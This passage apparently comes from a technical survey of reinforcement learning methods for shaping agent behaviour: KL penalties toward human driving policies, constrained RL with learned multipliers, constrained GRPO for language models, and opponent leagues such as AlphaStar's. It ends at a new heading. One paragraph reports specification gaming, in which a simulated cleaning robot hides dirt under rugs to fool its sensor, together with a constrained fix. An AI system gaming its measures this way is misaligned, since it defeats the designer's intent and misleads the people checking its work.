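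In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a traffic model with 3.2 million parameters, trained on the whole dataset, as the reference policy. It takes the entire scene as input. The self-play policy has only 65,000 parameters and receives only what is within 50 metres of its own car. Both choose among the same 200 short movements, so the KL divergence can be calculated exactly as a sum of 200 terms. They used $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ and added a reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its reference probability. They trained the self-play policy for a billion steps on 10,000 scenes.

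Waymo's benchmark for simulated traffic scores realism from 0 to 1, based on how likely the recorded speeds, distances between cars and positions on the road are under the simulated behaviour. SPACeR scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play on the task reward alone. An earlier penalty method, with a simpler reference policy that used only the local surroundings, scored 0.716. In the closest simulated run, the average distance from the recorded path fell from 12.7 metres to 4.1.

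The reference model was even more realistic, scoring 0.766, but it collided in 6% of cases and left the road in 9%. Chang and colleagues report lower rates of both for SPACeR. SPACeR also simulated about 212 scenes per second, compared with 22.5 for the larger model. This speed matters to engineers who want to test a self-driving car in millions of simulated encounters.

Nearly all of the gain came from the KL penalty. In a separate comparison, self-play on the task reward scored 0.70, adding only the reward for likely actions gave 0.69, and adding only the KL penalty to the reward for reaching the goal gave 0.73. The mathematics suggests why. The penalty can be split into two parts:

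$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\tau(a) + H(\pi)$$

The sum is the expected reward for likely actions, and $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which acts as a reward for varied behaviour. Without the entropy term, the best policy always takes the same action. In the earlier two-action example at $\lambda = 0.05$, the agent would choose the conventional action every time, instead of 54.9% of the time. People don't all do the same thing at a junction, but Chang and colleagues found that the likelihood reward alone made the agent's behaviour less varied.

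With the KL penalty, removing the reward for reaching the goal did not make the driving less realistic, because the reference policy already reflected drivers' tendency to head towards a destination.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested how much human data the method needs. They trained references on about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving, all by the human drivers of Waymo's own recording cars. Each self-play policy then learned from scratch for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The penalty was $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$ with $\lambda = 0.075$, calculated in the situations the agent encountered. One consumer graphics card can complete this training in 15 hours.

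The policies were tested on 10,000 new scenes in which the agent drove one car and everyone else followed their recorded paths. The recorded cars can't react to the agent and sometimes hit it from behind, so the tests also counted the collisions that the agent caused.

| Measure | No penalty | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions caused by the agent | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
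| All collisions | 2.7% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Reached the goal with no collision and without leaving the road | 96.7% | 94.1% | 96.8% | 97.6% |

With 30 minutes of human data, the agent caused a third as many collisions but left the road more than twice as often. These effects cancelled out, so the share of fully successful trips barely changed. That share alone therefore doesn't show how the penalty affected the agent's driving.

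The collisions that the agent caused were also less serious with the penalty. The share that changed the agent's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% of 213 collisions to 2.0% of 62, or from roughly 50 severe crashes to one.

Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and didn't improve with more. These scores aren't directly comparable with SPACeR's because the two projects used different simulators and test scenes, but the gains are of a similar size. When driving among copies of itself, the agent collided in 0.2% of cases instead of 1.0%, so following human habits didn't make it worse at self-play.

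The results come from the best policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained, so it is unclear how much they would vary across repeated training runs. Besides human data, the number of road scenes used in self-play also mattered. With ten scenes instead of 50,000, the agent with the 30-minute reference caused collisions in 14% of tests. In the 200 test scenes where the most paths crossed, agents with a penalty still caused collisions in 2% to 3% of cases.

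### When the reference is a poor guide

A reference inherits the mistakes of the people it imitates and adds its own, but the task reward evidently corrects many of them. The 30-minute driving reference completed only 37% of the test scenes without a collision or leaving the road, yet the agent trained with it completed 96.8%. Chang and colleagues likewise got a realism score of 0.73 using a small reference that scored only 0.64 itself.

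An agent penalised for departing from a human reference policy $\tau$ is best at correcting the human mistakes that most reduce its return, but how often it still makes them depends heavily on the direction of the KL penalty. For example, if people make a mistake 2% of the time, the mistake lowers the expected return by 0.5, and the penalty weight is $\lambda = 0.075$, an agent trained with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ makes the mistake about 0.003% of the time. With $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$, it makes the mistake 0.26% of the time, about a hundred times as often, because this penalty forces it to keep some probability on every action people take.

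This may partly explain why Cornelisse and colleagues' cars left the road more often. The simulator also counted the human drivers as leaving the road, in about 0.8% of scenes when it reproduced their exact paths and in 1.2% when it rounded their movements to the choices available to the agent. Some of the extra departures could therefore come from accurately copying human driving, or from errors in the maps.

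The realism score can have the same fault. Chang and colleagues show a scene in which sensor errors made two recorded cars appear to collide, and the benchmark gave simulated cars lower scores for avoiding the crash. A high score is good evidence that an agent resembles the recordings but weaker evidence that it drives well.

#### Situations that people never get into

The reference policy assigns probabilities to actions in every situation, even when a car is standing sideways across a motorway. Human recordings contain almost no situations like this, so the probabilities are guesses, but the penalty pulls the agent towards them as strongly as it does on an ordinary road. Self-play produces many such situations because it starts with random driving.

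$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ can be especially awkward here, because an incorrect reference may give a sensible action a probability near zero. When Chang and colleagues tried the earlier penalty method with ordinary steering and acceleration controls, they had to set a floor of $10^{-20}$ on the reference probabilities to keep training stable. They argue that a large traffic model still gives useful guidance in situations outside the recordings. This seems plausible, but their tests don't isolate those situations.

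A reference policy built from too little data can make the agent perform worse. The 10-minute reference came from only 67 scenes, and the agent trained with it had more collisions overall and fewer successful trips than the agent trained with no penalty. Poor coverage of unusual situations is one likely cause, but the reference was also worse in ordinary traffic.

#### Better strategies than the human one

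The penalty discourages good new ideas as well as strange conventions. Under $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$, an action that people choose once in a thousand times has to be worth $\lambda\ln 999$, or about $6.9\lambda$, more than the usual action before the agent chooses it half the time. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and a win scores 1, that difference is about 0.69. Jacob and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games, piKL ends up close to an equilibrium of the original game, with a possible shortfall that grows in proportion to $\lambda$.

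Whether the sacrifice is worth making depends on what the designer wants. With the penalty, Cornelisse and colleagues' agent took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 without it. At their discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, that delay reduces the value of the reward for reaching the goal by 23%. The slower driver is therefore worse by the written reward, but nobody wanted a car that rushes to its destination, and the reward did not include that preference.

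The sacrifice is harder to justify for an agent that is meant to win. AlphaStar became stronger with a penalty for deviating from human play, but it was still learning skills that people already had. Once an agent plays better than its reference, the designer can lower $\lambda$ or replace the reference with a newer copy of the agent. Either change lets the agent improve, but also lets it drift away from human conventions, as DNVI did. Diplodocus partly avoids this dilemma by using different weights for different players, which keeps the simulated opponents close to human play while leaving the agent's own moves almost unrestricted.

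## Requiring a level of behaviour instead of weighting it

Lane penalties, style rewards and KL penalties all need a weight, and the right weight can change during training. In the earlier roaming example, any penalty above 0.0005 per step kept a hero in its lane. If roaming later adds twice as much to the probability of winning, because the heroes get better at it or the game's makers change the map, the penalty has to exceed 0.001. A penalty of 0.0007 would then stop working.

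The problem grows with the number of behaviours. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated character to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements. It had to look at a marker at least 90% of the time, stay out of lava at least 99% of the time, and keep its energy up at least 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights per behaviour, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination. When the marker was the only requirement, all seven agents met it and many also did the task well. With lava added, only 2 of 49 agents met both requirements and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of 343 did.

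A designer often knows the level of behaviour they want, such as a medic who is out of role at most 10% of the time, but not the weight that produces it. A trade-off curve like the one Capobianco and colleagues plotted lets the designer look up the weight after training. Constrained reinforcement learning takes the level as input and finds the weight during training.

### The limit and the multiplier

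A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement learning problem with a second quantity, the cost, that has to stay below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

$J_R$ is the expected task reward and $J_C$ is the expected cost. For the medic, the cost is 1 at each step out of role and 0 otherwise, so the average cost per step is the share of time the medic spends out of role. Here, $d$ is 0.1.

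The usual method combines the two into one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The number $\lambda$ is the multiplier. At any given moment, the agent simply trains on $r - \lambda c$, the task reward minus a penalty. But the program keeps measuring the cost and adjusts the penalty to match:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

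Here $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, $\eta$ is 2, and the medic is out of role 30%, 12% and then 5% of the time in three successive measurements.

| Time out of role | Excess over the limit | Change in $\lambda$ | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.20 | +0.40 | 0.90 |
| 12% | 0.02 | +0.04 | 0.94 |
| 5% | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.84 |

The multiplier $\lambda$ falls in the last row because the medic now follows its role more strictly than the designer required, possibly at the expense of winning. If the medic would stay in role without any penalty, $\lambda$ drops to zero and the medic is trained on the task reward alone.

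The multiplier also keeps a running total of past excesses, scaled by the step size. It has risen by 0.34, which is the summed excess of 0.17 multiplied by the step size of 2. Over the three measurements, the excess averages 5.7 percentage points above the limit. If $\lambda$ eventually stops growing, this average must fall towards zero or below as measurements accumulate. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove a bound of this kind for a team of agents with a shared limit.

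A limit can also require behaviour that a fixed weight can't reliably produce. If leaving the role is always worth 0.05 to the medic, it always leaves when the penalty is below 0.05 and always stays when the penalty is above 0.05. Leaving 10% of the time requires some randomness, which lowers the medic's expected reward unless the penalty is exactly 0.05.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that, given infinite data, the method converges to the best policy within the limit for a single agent in a fixed environment. Shmueli and Shperberg point out that this can fail for a team whose members choose their actions separately. The team policy that is optimal under the best multiplier may still not be the best one within the limit.

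### Direct Behavior Specification

Roy and colleagues developed their version of the method for video game characters. They made every cost an indicator, which is 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't, so the designer can write each limit as a percentage of time. With costs on other scales, researchers have sometimes had to train an unconstrained agent first to find out what limit would be reasonable.

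The method's two test environments were Arena, which is small, and OpenWorld, a large map with buildings, mountains, tunnels and pads that launch the character into the air.

| Requirement | Arena | OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | at least 99% of episodes | at least 80% of episodes |
| Looks away from the marker | at most 10% of the time | at most 10% |
| Is off the ground | at most 40% | at most 40% |
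| Is in lava | at most 1% | at most 0.1% |
| Is low on energy | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Exceeds the speed limit | at most 1% | no limit |

Each limit has its own multiplier. If a behaviour takes a long time to learn, its multiplier keeps growing until the penalty far outweighs everything else. To demonstrate this, Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replaced the requirement with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. By then, the agent's performance had collapsed.

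Their remedy was to make the weights add up to 1. Each limit $k$ has an underlying number $z_k$, which rises and falls with the measured excess, and the multiplier is

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The remaining weight, $\lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k$, goes to the task reward, and the constant $a_0$ gives that reward its own term in the normalising sum. With two limits and $a_0 = z_1 = z_2 = 0$, the task and the two limits each have a weight of a third. If $z_1$ rises to 3, the first limit's weight rises to 0.91 and the other two weights fall to 0.045 each. Training stays stable, but the agent has little incentive to do the task until it meets the first limit.

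With all five limits in Arena, the agent got stuck this way, learning to respect every limit but never to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues therefore made success a requirement too, with its own multiplier, $\lambda_S$. The version that worked best, which they call a bootstrap constraint, weights the detailed reward for approaching the goal by the larger of $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_S$. An agent that rarely succeeds is pushed hard towards the goal, even if it breaks other limits on the way, and it can learn to respect them later.

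With the bootstrap constraint, the agents in Arena met all the requirements within 10 million steps, averaged over five training runs. In OpenWorld, with four limits on behaviour, training also succeeded, taking up to 50 million steps.

The 343 agents with hand-picked weights trained for about a billion steps in total, a hundred times as many as one constrained agent in Arena, even though they faced three requirements instead of five. But each trained for just 3 million steps, and some might have succeeded with more. So the experiment is strong evidence that searching for weights takes a lot of training, but weaker evidence that none of the 343 combinations could have worked.

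The method still requires someone to choose the limits, the success rate and how fast the multipliers change. When Roy and colleagues updated the multipliers very often, using data partly from older versions of the agent, the multipliers overshot and failed to settle. Their agents also had no opponents, so suitable multipliers were easier to find than they would be in self-play.

### Limits in team battles

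Shmueli and Shperberg applied a limit to a game with enemies, although the enemies followed a script instead of learning. They set the limit on casualties to zero in a StarCraft battle between two groups of eight soldiers. The cost is the number of soldiers lost, plus the number of survivors if any enemies remain at the end. A weight of 1 makes cost and reward count equally in each update.

| Weight on the cost | Cost per battle | Battles won |
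|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.3 | 63% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.8 | 97% |
| Learned multiplier, which reached 0.54 | 2.1 | 95% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.0 | 0% |

These results are averages over three training runs. The learned multiplier did almost as well as the best fixed weight, and nobody had to search for that weight first. At a weight of 5, the agents avoided combat altogether, so they won nothing and were penalised for all eight survivors. A more reactive update rule pushed the multiplier above 8, with the same result.

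A limit of zero is a poor choice for this method because the excess can never be negative, so the multiplier can never fall. If the multiplier grows large enough to stop the agents from fighting, the excess is 8 in every battle and the multiplier rises even faster. With a limit of one or two soldiers, it would at least fall whenever the agents did better than required.

### Limits for language models

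*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) brought indicator costs and learned multipliers to language models. It builds on GRPO, a training method in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

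If the program adds up rewards and penalties before this division, the multipliers no longer weight the penalties as intended. For example, if the reward and a penalty have equal weights but the reward varies ten times as much between answers, the reward has ten times as much influence on the update. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by standardising the reward and each penalty separately before applying the weights.

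This approach was tested on a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's route from camera images. The model had to avoid causing collisions, stay on the road and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. The overall score in this table combines safety, progress and comfort, and has a maximum of 1.

| Training | Overall score | Stayed on the road | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
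| Equal fixed weights | 0.490 | 66.1% | 0.954 |
| Fixed weights chosen from the model's known faults | 0.623 | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| Learned multipliers | 0.774 | 92.8% | 0.796 |

With both sets of fixed weights, the car made more progress but left the road more often than before training. The learned multipliers corrected this, but the car still fell well short of 99% on staying on the road, at least in these unusually difficult test scenes. A reward that dropped to zero after any serious violation scored 0.612, which was worse than no reinforcement learning. Girgis and colleagues think this is because such a reward gives no credit for partial improvement.

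They also trained models to solve school maths problems in as few words as possible, with correctness as one of the constraints. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, got 88.7% right, compared with 76.8% for an earlier method without constraints, but its answers were twice as long. An older constrained method based on PPO did about as well, at 89.1%, and scored slightly higher than GRPO with multipliers on a second set of driving scenes. The new method's advantage over older constrained ones is therefore modest.

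### Having a language model choose the weights

Instead of setting limits, a designer can describe the desired behaviour in words and let a language model adjust the weights. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), at Electronic Arts and the Swedish university KTH, tried this in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*. They asked for agents that would drive round a racetrack as fast as possible without leaving it. OpenAI's o3 model proposed weights for four reward terms, the researchers trained agents with them, and o3 then used a summary of the results to propose new weights. A human expert did the same job using the same kind of summaries, and neither the expert nor o3 could watch the car.

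| Round | Laps completed, language model | Laps completed, human expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The abstract gives the first-round improvement as 9% to 74%, but the detailed results start at 12.4%. The language model produced a usable agent sooner, but the expert eventually produced a better one. Their best agents were about equally fast, but the expert's left the track in 6.4% of attempts and the language model's in 14.8%.

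The expert's final round illustrates how sensitive an agent can be to a weight. The appendix includes a history of weights whose results match the expert's, and it shows that the penalty for leaving the track had just doubled from 50 to 100. More than half of the attempts then ran out of time, presumably because the cars became too cautious. Some of the drop may also be bad luck, since results across the five training runs had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. Either way, a designer would keep the agent from round 4.

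This result comes from one expert, one language model and one track, and newer language models might do better. The main practical difference from a multiplier is that each adjustment takes more training, because the language model changes the weights only after a complete round of training, while a multiplier changes during a single run. But a multiplier needs a numerical limit for every behaviour, and a designer may find it easier to describe what they want in words.

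### When the opponents are learning too

*Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) shows that each player faces an ordinary constrained problem if the other players' policies are fixed. In self-play, those policies keep changing, so a multiplier that was right earlier in training may no longer be right.

A rock-paper-scissors example, derived rather than tested by experiment, shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose the designer limits rock to 10% of throws, both players share a multiplier that starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1, and they reach equilibrium between updates. As shown earlier, a penalty below 1 leaves rock at a third of throws. Each update therefore adds 0.1 × (0.333 − 0.1) = 0.023 to the multiplier, which rises for 43 updates without making rock any rarer.

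Then the multiplier passes 1, and the players stop using rock entirely. Each update now subtracts 0.01 from the multiplier until it drops below 1, and the players go back to using rock a third of the time. Over time, they do this after 30% of the updates and never use rock after the other 70%. The average is exactly 10%, so the agents appear to meet the limit in the training records, but no version of the agent played rock 10% of the time. A designer should therefore measure the saved agent, not the average over training.

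There is also a steady solution, in which the multiplier stays at exactly 1 and both players choose rock 10% of the time and scissors 90%. It meets the limit, but a new opponent who always plays rock would win 90% of games and draw the rest. Adjusting the multiplier can find the penalty that enforces a limit even when that limit makes the players easy to beat.

Slower multipliers give the agents more time to adapt between changes. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which each agent has its own multiplier, whose learning rate shrinks faster than the agent's. Slowing the multipliers wouldn't help with rock, however, because the jump at 1 comes from the game. Freezing the multipliers doesn't always work either. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) reports a self-play experiment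 in which agents could reach some approximate equilibria only if the multipliers kept changing.

#### Rare but serious breaches

An agent can meet a limit on average and still fail seriously in individual games. A medic that ignores its role for one entire game in ten meets a 10% limit, but its teammates in that game effectively have no medic. Shmueli and Shperberg note that their guarantee also covers only the long-run average and does not bound how many individual battles exceed the limit.

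The designer can add a second limit that counts whole games, for example by allowing the medic to be out of role for more than 20% of a game in at most 1% of games. This limit is harder to learn because the agent gets only one piece of evidence per game. If an action must never happen, blocking it directly, as OpenAI Five's scripts did with purchases, is safer than relying on any average.

#### Limits that players cannot meet together

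Some limits can be met by one player but not by both at once. Suppose a designer wants a football team to have the ball at least 60% of the time. A strong team can do this against a weak one, but two copies of the same team will average 50% each. Each copy falls short by an average of 10 percentage points, so the multiplier keeps growing without limit. Making the weights add up to 1, as Roy and colleagues do, would keep training stable, but the weight on winning would shrink towards zero.

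The theory generally excludes such cases. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), for example, assumes that some policy meets every limit with some margin. In self-play, the designer has to check this assumption for all the players at once. If a multiplier keeps rising while the behaviour stays the same, the players may be unable to meet the limit, although the rock example shows that this can also happen when they can meet it. For possession, a fairer test would apply the 60% requirement only in games against a fixed, weaker opponent.

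### The measure still has to be right

A multiplier can enforce only the constraint that the designer wrote. If that constraint defines the medic's role as staying near teammates, an agent can satisfy it without healing anyone. A language model that adjusts weights has the same problem if the summary includes distance but not healing.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) shows how much knowledge a good cost function can require. A simulated robot earned reward when a sensor no longer detected dirt, so it learned to cover the dirt with rugs. Osei added a fixed penalty for covering dirt and for still carrying it at the end, and also trained the robot on demonstrations of honest cleaning. The robot stopped using rugs and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt to the bin. The penalty could work because it applied to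 every way of fooling the sensor in a room of 25 squares, and Osei could prove that there were no others. A designer can't expect to write such a complete list for a game as large as Dota 2.

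## Curricula of opponents, scenarios and schedules

A designer can also change an agent's behaviour without measuring that behaviour at all. Training maximises the return averaged over the games the agent plays:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim q,\; e \sim \rho}\big[R(\pi, o, e)\big]$$

Here $o$ is an opponent drawn from a distribution $q$, $e$ is a scenario (a map, a starting position or a set of rules) drawn from $\rho$, and $R$ is the return. A behaviour term changes $R$, while a curriculum changes $q$ and $\rho$, often during training. The agent learns what gives a high return in the games it plays.

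The mix of training opponents can determine what an agent learns, as a simple calculation for rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose the opponents play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. On average, paper then gains 0.25 per game, rock breaks even and scissors loses 0.25, so the agent learns to play paper although nobody rewarded that move specifically. If the designer later has the opponents play all three moves equally often, paper no longer has an advantage.

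A curriculum can therefore teach an agent only behaviour that increases its reward against some opponent or in some scenario. No choice of opponents will teach a robot to clean quietly if noise never reduces its reward.

### Three fighting styles in one pool

In the online game Blade & Soul, two players duel until one has no health left or three minutes have passed. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) describes an aggressive, a balanced and a defensive agent trained at NCSOFT, the game's maker. All three received 10 for a win and −10 for a loss, plus a reward for gains in health relative to the opponent, with full health counting as 10. Three further settings defined their styles.

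| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per time step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight of own health to opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Penalty for distance from the opponent | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Average length of a fight (result) | 67 seconds | 92 seconds | 180 seconds |

The agents act ten times per second, so over a full three-minute fight the aggressive agent accumulates 14.4 in time penalties, more than the reward for a win. Discounting makes the time pressure much milder, because with a discount factor of 0.995 the future penalties never add up to more than 0.008 / 0.005 = 1.6. If both fighters lose the same amount of health, the net health reward is zero for the aggressive and balanced agents and negative for the defensive one.

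Oh and colleagues report only one measure of adherence, fight length, and it differs in the intended direction. Nearly all of the defensive agent's fights must have run to the time limit.

These settings are ordinary behaviour terms, and the curriculum is in the choice of opponents. Each agent regularly saved a copy of its network to a pool that all three shared, and drew its opponents from that pool, so every agent trained against every style. The share of an agent's games played against the most recent copies of each style fell steadily from 80% at the start of training to 10%. Recent opponents help an agent adapt quickly, while older ones stop it from forgetting what it has learned.

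Suppose the pool holds 300 copies, of which 30 count as recent. When 80% of games use recent copies, each recent copy appears in 2.7% of games and each older one in 0.07%. When that share falls to 10%, every copy appears in 0.33% of games. In this example, the schedule starts close to ordinary self-play and ends with an even draw from the whole history.

Each agent then played 1,000 fights against an ordinary self-play agent, which had trained against its own past copies without style rewards. The aggressive agent won 59.5%, the balanced one 63.8% and the defensive one 63.2%. But these agents differed from the ordinary one in both rewards and opponents. To isolate the effect of the opponents, Oh and colleagues trained three more agents with the same style rewards but separate opponent pools, so that each met only its own style. This table shows how both sets did against separately trained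 agents of the other two styles.

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the shared pool | 64.8% | 79.6% | 75.3% |
| Trained in a separate pool | 64.7% | 72.1% | 56.5% |

The shared pool made no difference to the aggressive agent. Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps attacking forces every opponent to fight back, so its experience is much the same against any of them. The defensive agent's experience probably depends more on its opponent, because defensive copies that train only with each other seldom attack and so get little practice at defending. Each figure comes from 7,000 games but only one trained agent.

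The agents also fought five professional players, with an average delay of 230 milliseconds to match human reactions. The aggressive agent won 11 of 12 games, the balanced one 5 of 12 and the defensive one 5 of 10. The aggressive style had been the weakest of the three against the ordinary self-play agent. One explanation, from interviews with the players, is that people often need a break between exchanges and the aggressive agent never gave them one. Self-play would not have revealed this advantage, because copies of an agent don't get tired.

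### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind gave the agents in AlphaStar's league different roles by choosing different opponents for them. The league trained 12 agents for 44 days, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of StarCraft's three races. Frozen copies of these agents, almost 900 by the end, stayed in the league as opponents.

- **Main agents** are the ones that DeepMind entered against people. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% are against past main agents that they can no longer beat and past main exploiters.
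- **Main exploiters** play only against main agents, current or past. When one beats all three current main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, a copy joins the league and the exploiter starts again from the network that imitates human players.
- **League exploiters** play against past players from the whole league, looking for a strategy that none of them can beat. They start again with a probability of 25% each time a copy joins the league.

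All the agents train to win, but only the main agents also receive pseudo-rewards for following human build orders. An exploiter specialises in other agents' weaknesses because of which opponents it plays and how often it restarts, not because it is rewarded for specialising.

An even draw from nearly 900 past players would waste many games on opponents that the agent always beats. Vinyals and colleagues therefore weighted the draw by the agent's probability $x$ of beating each opponent:

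$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}, \qquad f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p, \qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$$

The exponent $p$ controls how strongly the draw favours difficult opponents. Take three opponents, and let $p = 2$.

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Even draw | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33.3% | 0.9% | 20.9% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 23.4% | 58.1% |
| 10% | 33.3% | 75.7% | 20.9% |

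Main agents normally use the first weighting, because they must be able to beat everyone. Suppose an agent beats 99 past players 90% of the time but beats one exploiter only 10% of the time. Sampling opponents uniformly would give the exploiter 1% of the games, so the agent could almost ignore it. Weighting opponents by $(1-x)^2$ gives the exploiter 0.81 / (99 × 0.01 + 0.81) = 45% of the games.

An agent that loses nearly every game learns little about which of its actions were better. Struggling main agents therefore use the weighting $x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of about their own strength. Main exploiters that win less than 20% of their games against the current main agent use the same weighting and practise against its earlier versions first.

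OpenAI Five chose its past opponents by a different rule, which needed no estimate of win rates. Berner and colleagues gave each past version $i$ a score $q_i$ and drew it with probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. Whenever the current agent beat that version, its score fell by $0.01/(Np_i)$, where $N$ is the number of past versions. Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for some versions being drawn less often, so how fast a score falls on average depends only on how often the agent would beat that version. As a result, versions that the agent beats easily are drawn less and less often.

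DeepMind tested the league in smaller experiments on one map and one race. With main agents alone, the main agent had an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. But a rating isn't enough to judge an agent. Agents that played only the latest version of themselves were rated 1519, almost the same as the 1540 of agents that spent half their games on past players. Against the past version they found hardest to beat, however, the first group won 46% of games on average, while the second won about 70%.

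### Exploiters with a strategy to try

AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) saw the same decline in their own copy of the league but attributed it to the difficulty of finding weaknesses. An exploiter that starts again has to search the whole range of strategies by itself, and it is less likely to find one that wins as the main agent gets stronger. AlphaStar's losses on the public ladder to an uncommon early attack support the view that weaknesses remained.

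Huang and colleagues at Tencent gave some exploiters a human build order to follow, using the same kind of request that AlphaStar's main agents received. Some of these exploiters started from the latest main agent and refined a build order with which it already won often, which tends to expose faults in how the main agent controls its units. Others started from the imitation network and used a build order that the main agent had trouble following, which tends to expose faults in the main agent's strategy. Each exploiter kept one build order until it restarted, so it practised only that plan.

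Edit distance was a poor reward for the unfamiliar build orders, because exploiters produced the common units and skipped the critical ones. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded only the correct items before the first mistake. In the earlier example, the agent built a second pylon instead of a gateway, so it would get credit for one item out of five.

After ten days of training, the main agent from the new league and the main agent from a copy of AlphaStar's league each played every player from both leagues. The new league's agent won 84.1% of its games on average, and the copy's agent won 70.2%. The difference was far greater against each agent's most difficult opponent, where the new league's agent won 44% of its games and the copy's agent won 1%.

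The new agent also had a network that predicted the opponent's strategy and a reward for scouting, so the exploiters don't account for all of its improvement. In separate five-day tests that isolated the exploiters' effect, the main agent became more robust when exploiters followed random human build orders, and even more robust when they followed the targeted ones. After 50 days, the full system won 32 of 60 games against three professionals. Its win rate fell over each 20-game series as the players learned how it played.

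Leagues in general can run short of different strategies. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with less computing power, and its agents settled on a narrow set of strategies within five days. Han and colleagues then trained six imitation networks, each on human games that featured particular units or strategies, and started extra exploiters from them. The resulting league used a wider range of units and strategies, but people had chosen the starting points for the extra exploiters.

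### Phasing rewards out

The most useful games and rewards for a beginner may be the wrong ones for an expert. A simulated wrestler that can't stand will never win by accident, so a reward for winning alone teaches it nothing. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, gave such agents a dense reward, one that arrives at every step, for basics such as standing and moving forward. They then faded it out:

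$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]\,R$$

Here $s_t$ is the dense reward, $R$ is the match result, which counts only at the last step $T$, and $\alpha$ falls linearly to 0. The dense reward typically lasted for 10–15% of training.

In the wrestling game, a win scores 1,000 and a loss −1,000. Suppose a wrestler could also earn 1,000 over a match by standing up. Ignoring discounting, at $\alpha = 0.9$ standing up is worth 900, while the difference between winning and losing is only 200. The two are equal at $\alpha = 2/3$. At $\alpha = 0$, standing up matters only if it helps the wrestler win.

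Bansal and colleagues faded the bonus to zero, so it couldn't permanently favour a cautious wrestler as a fixed bonus could. This let them use a crude reward without tuning its weights, but the agent might still be stuck in a stance it learned early on.

A temporary reward is no use when the designer wants the behaviour for its own sake. In a penalty shootout, Bansal and colleagues gave a successful goalkeeper an extra reward of 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end. They kept these rewards because the goalkeeper looked more realistic with them.

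### Phasing actions in

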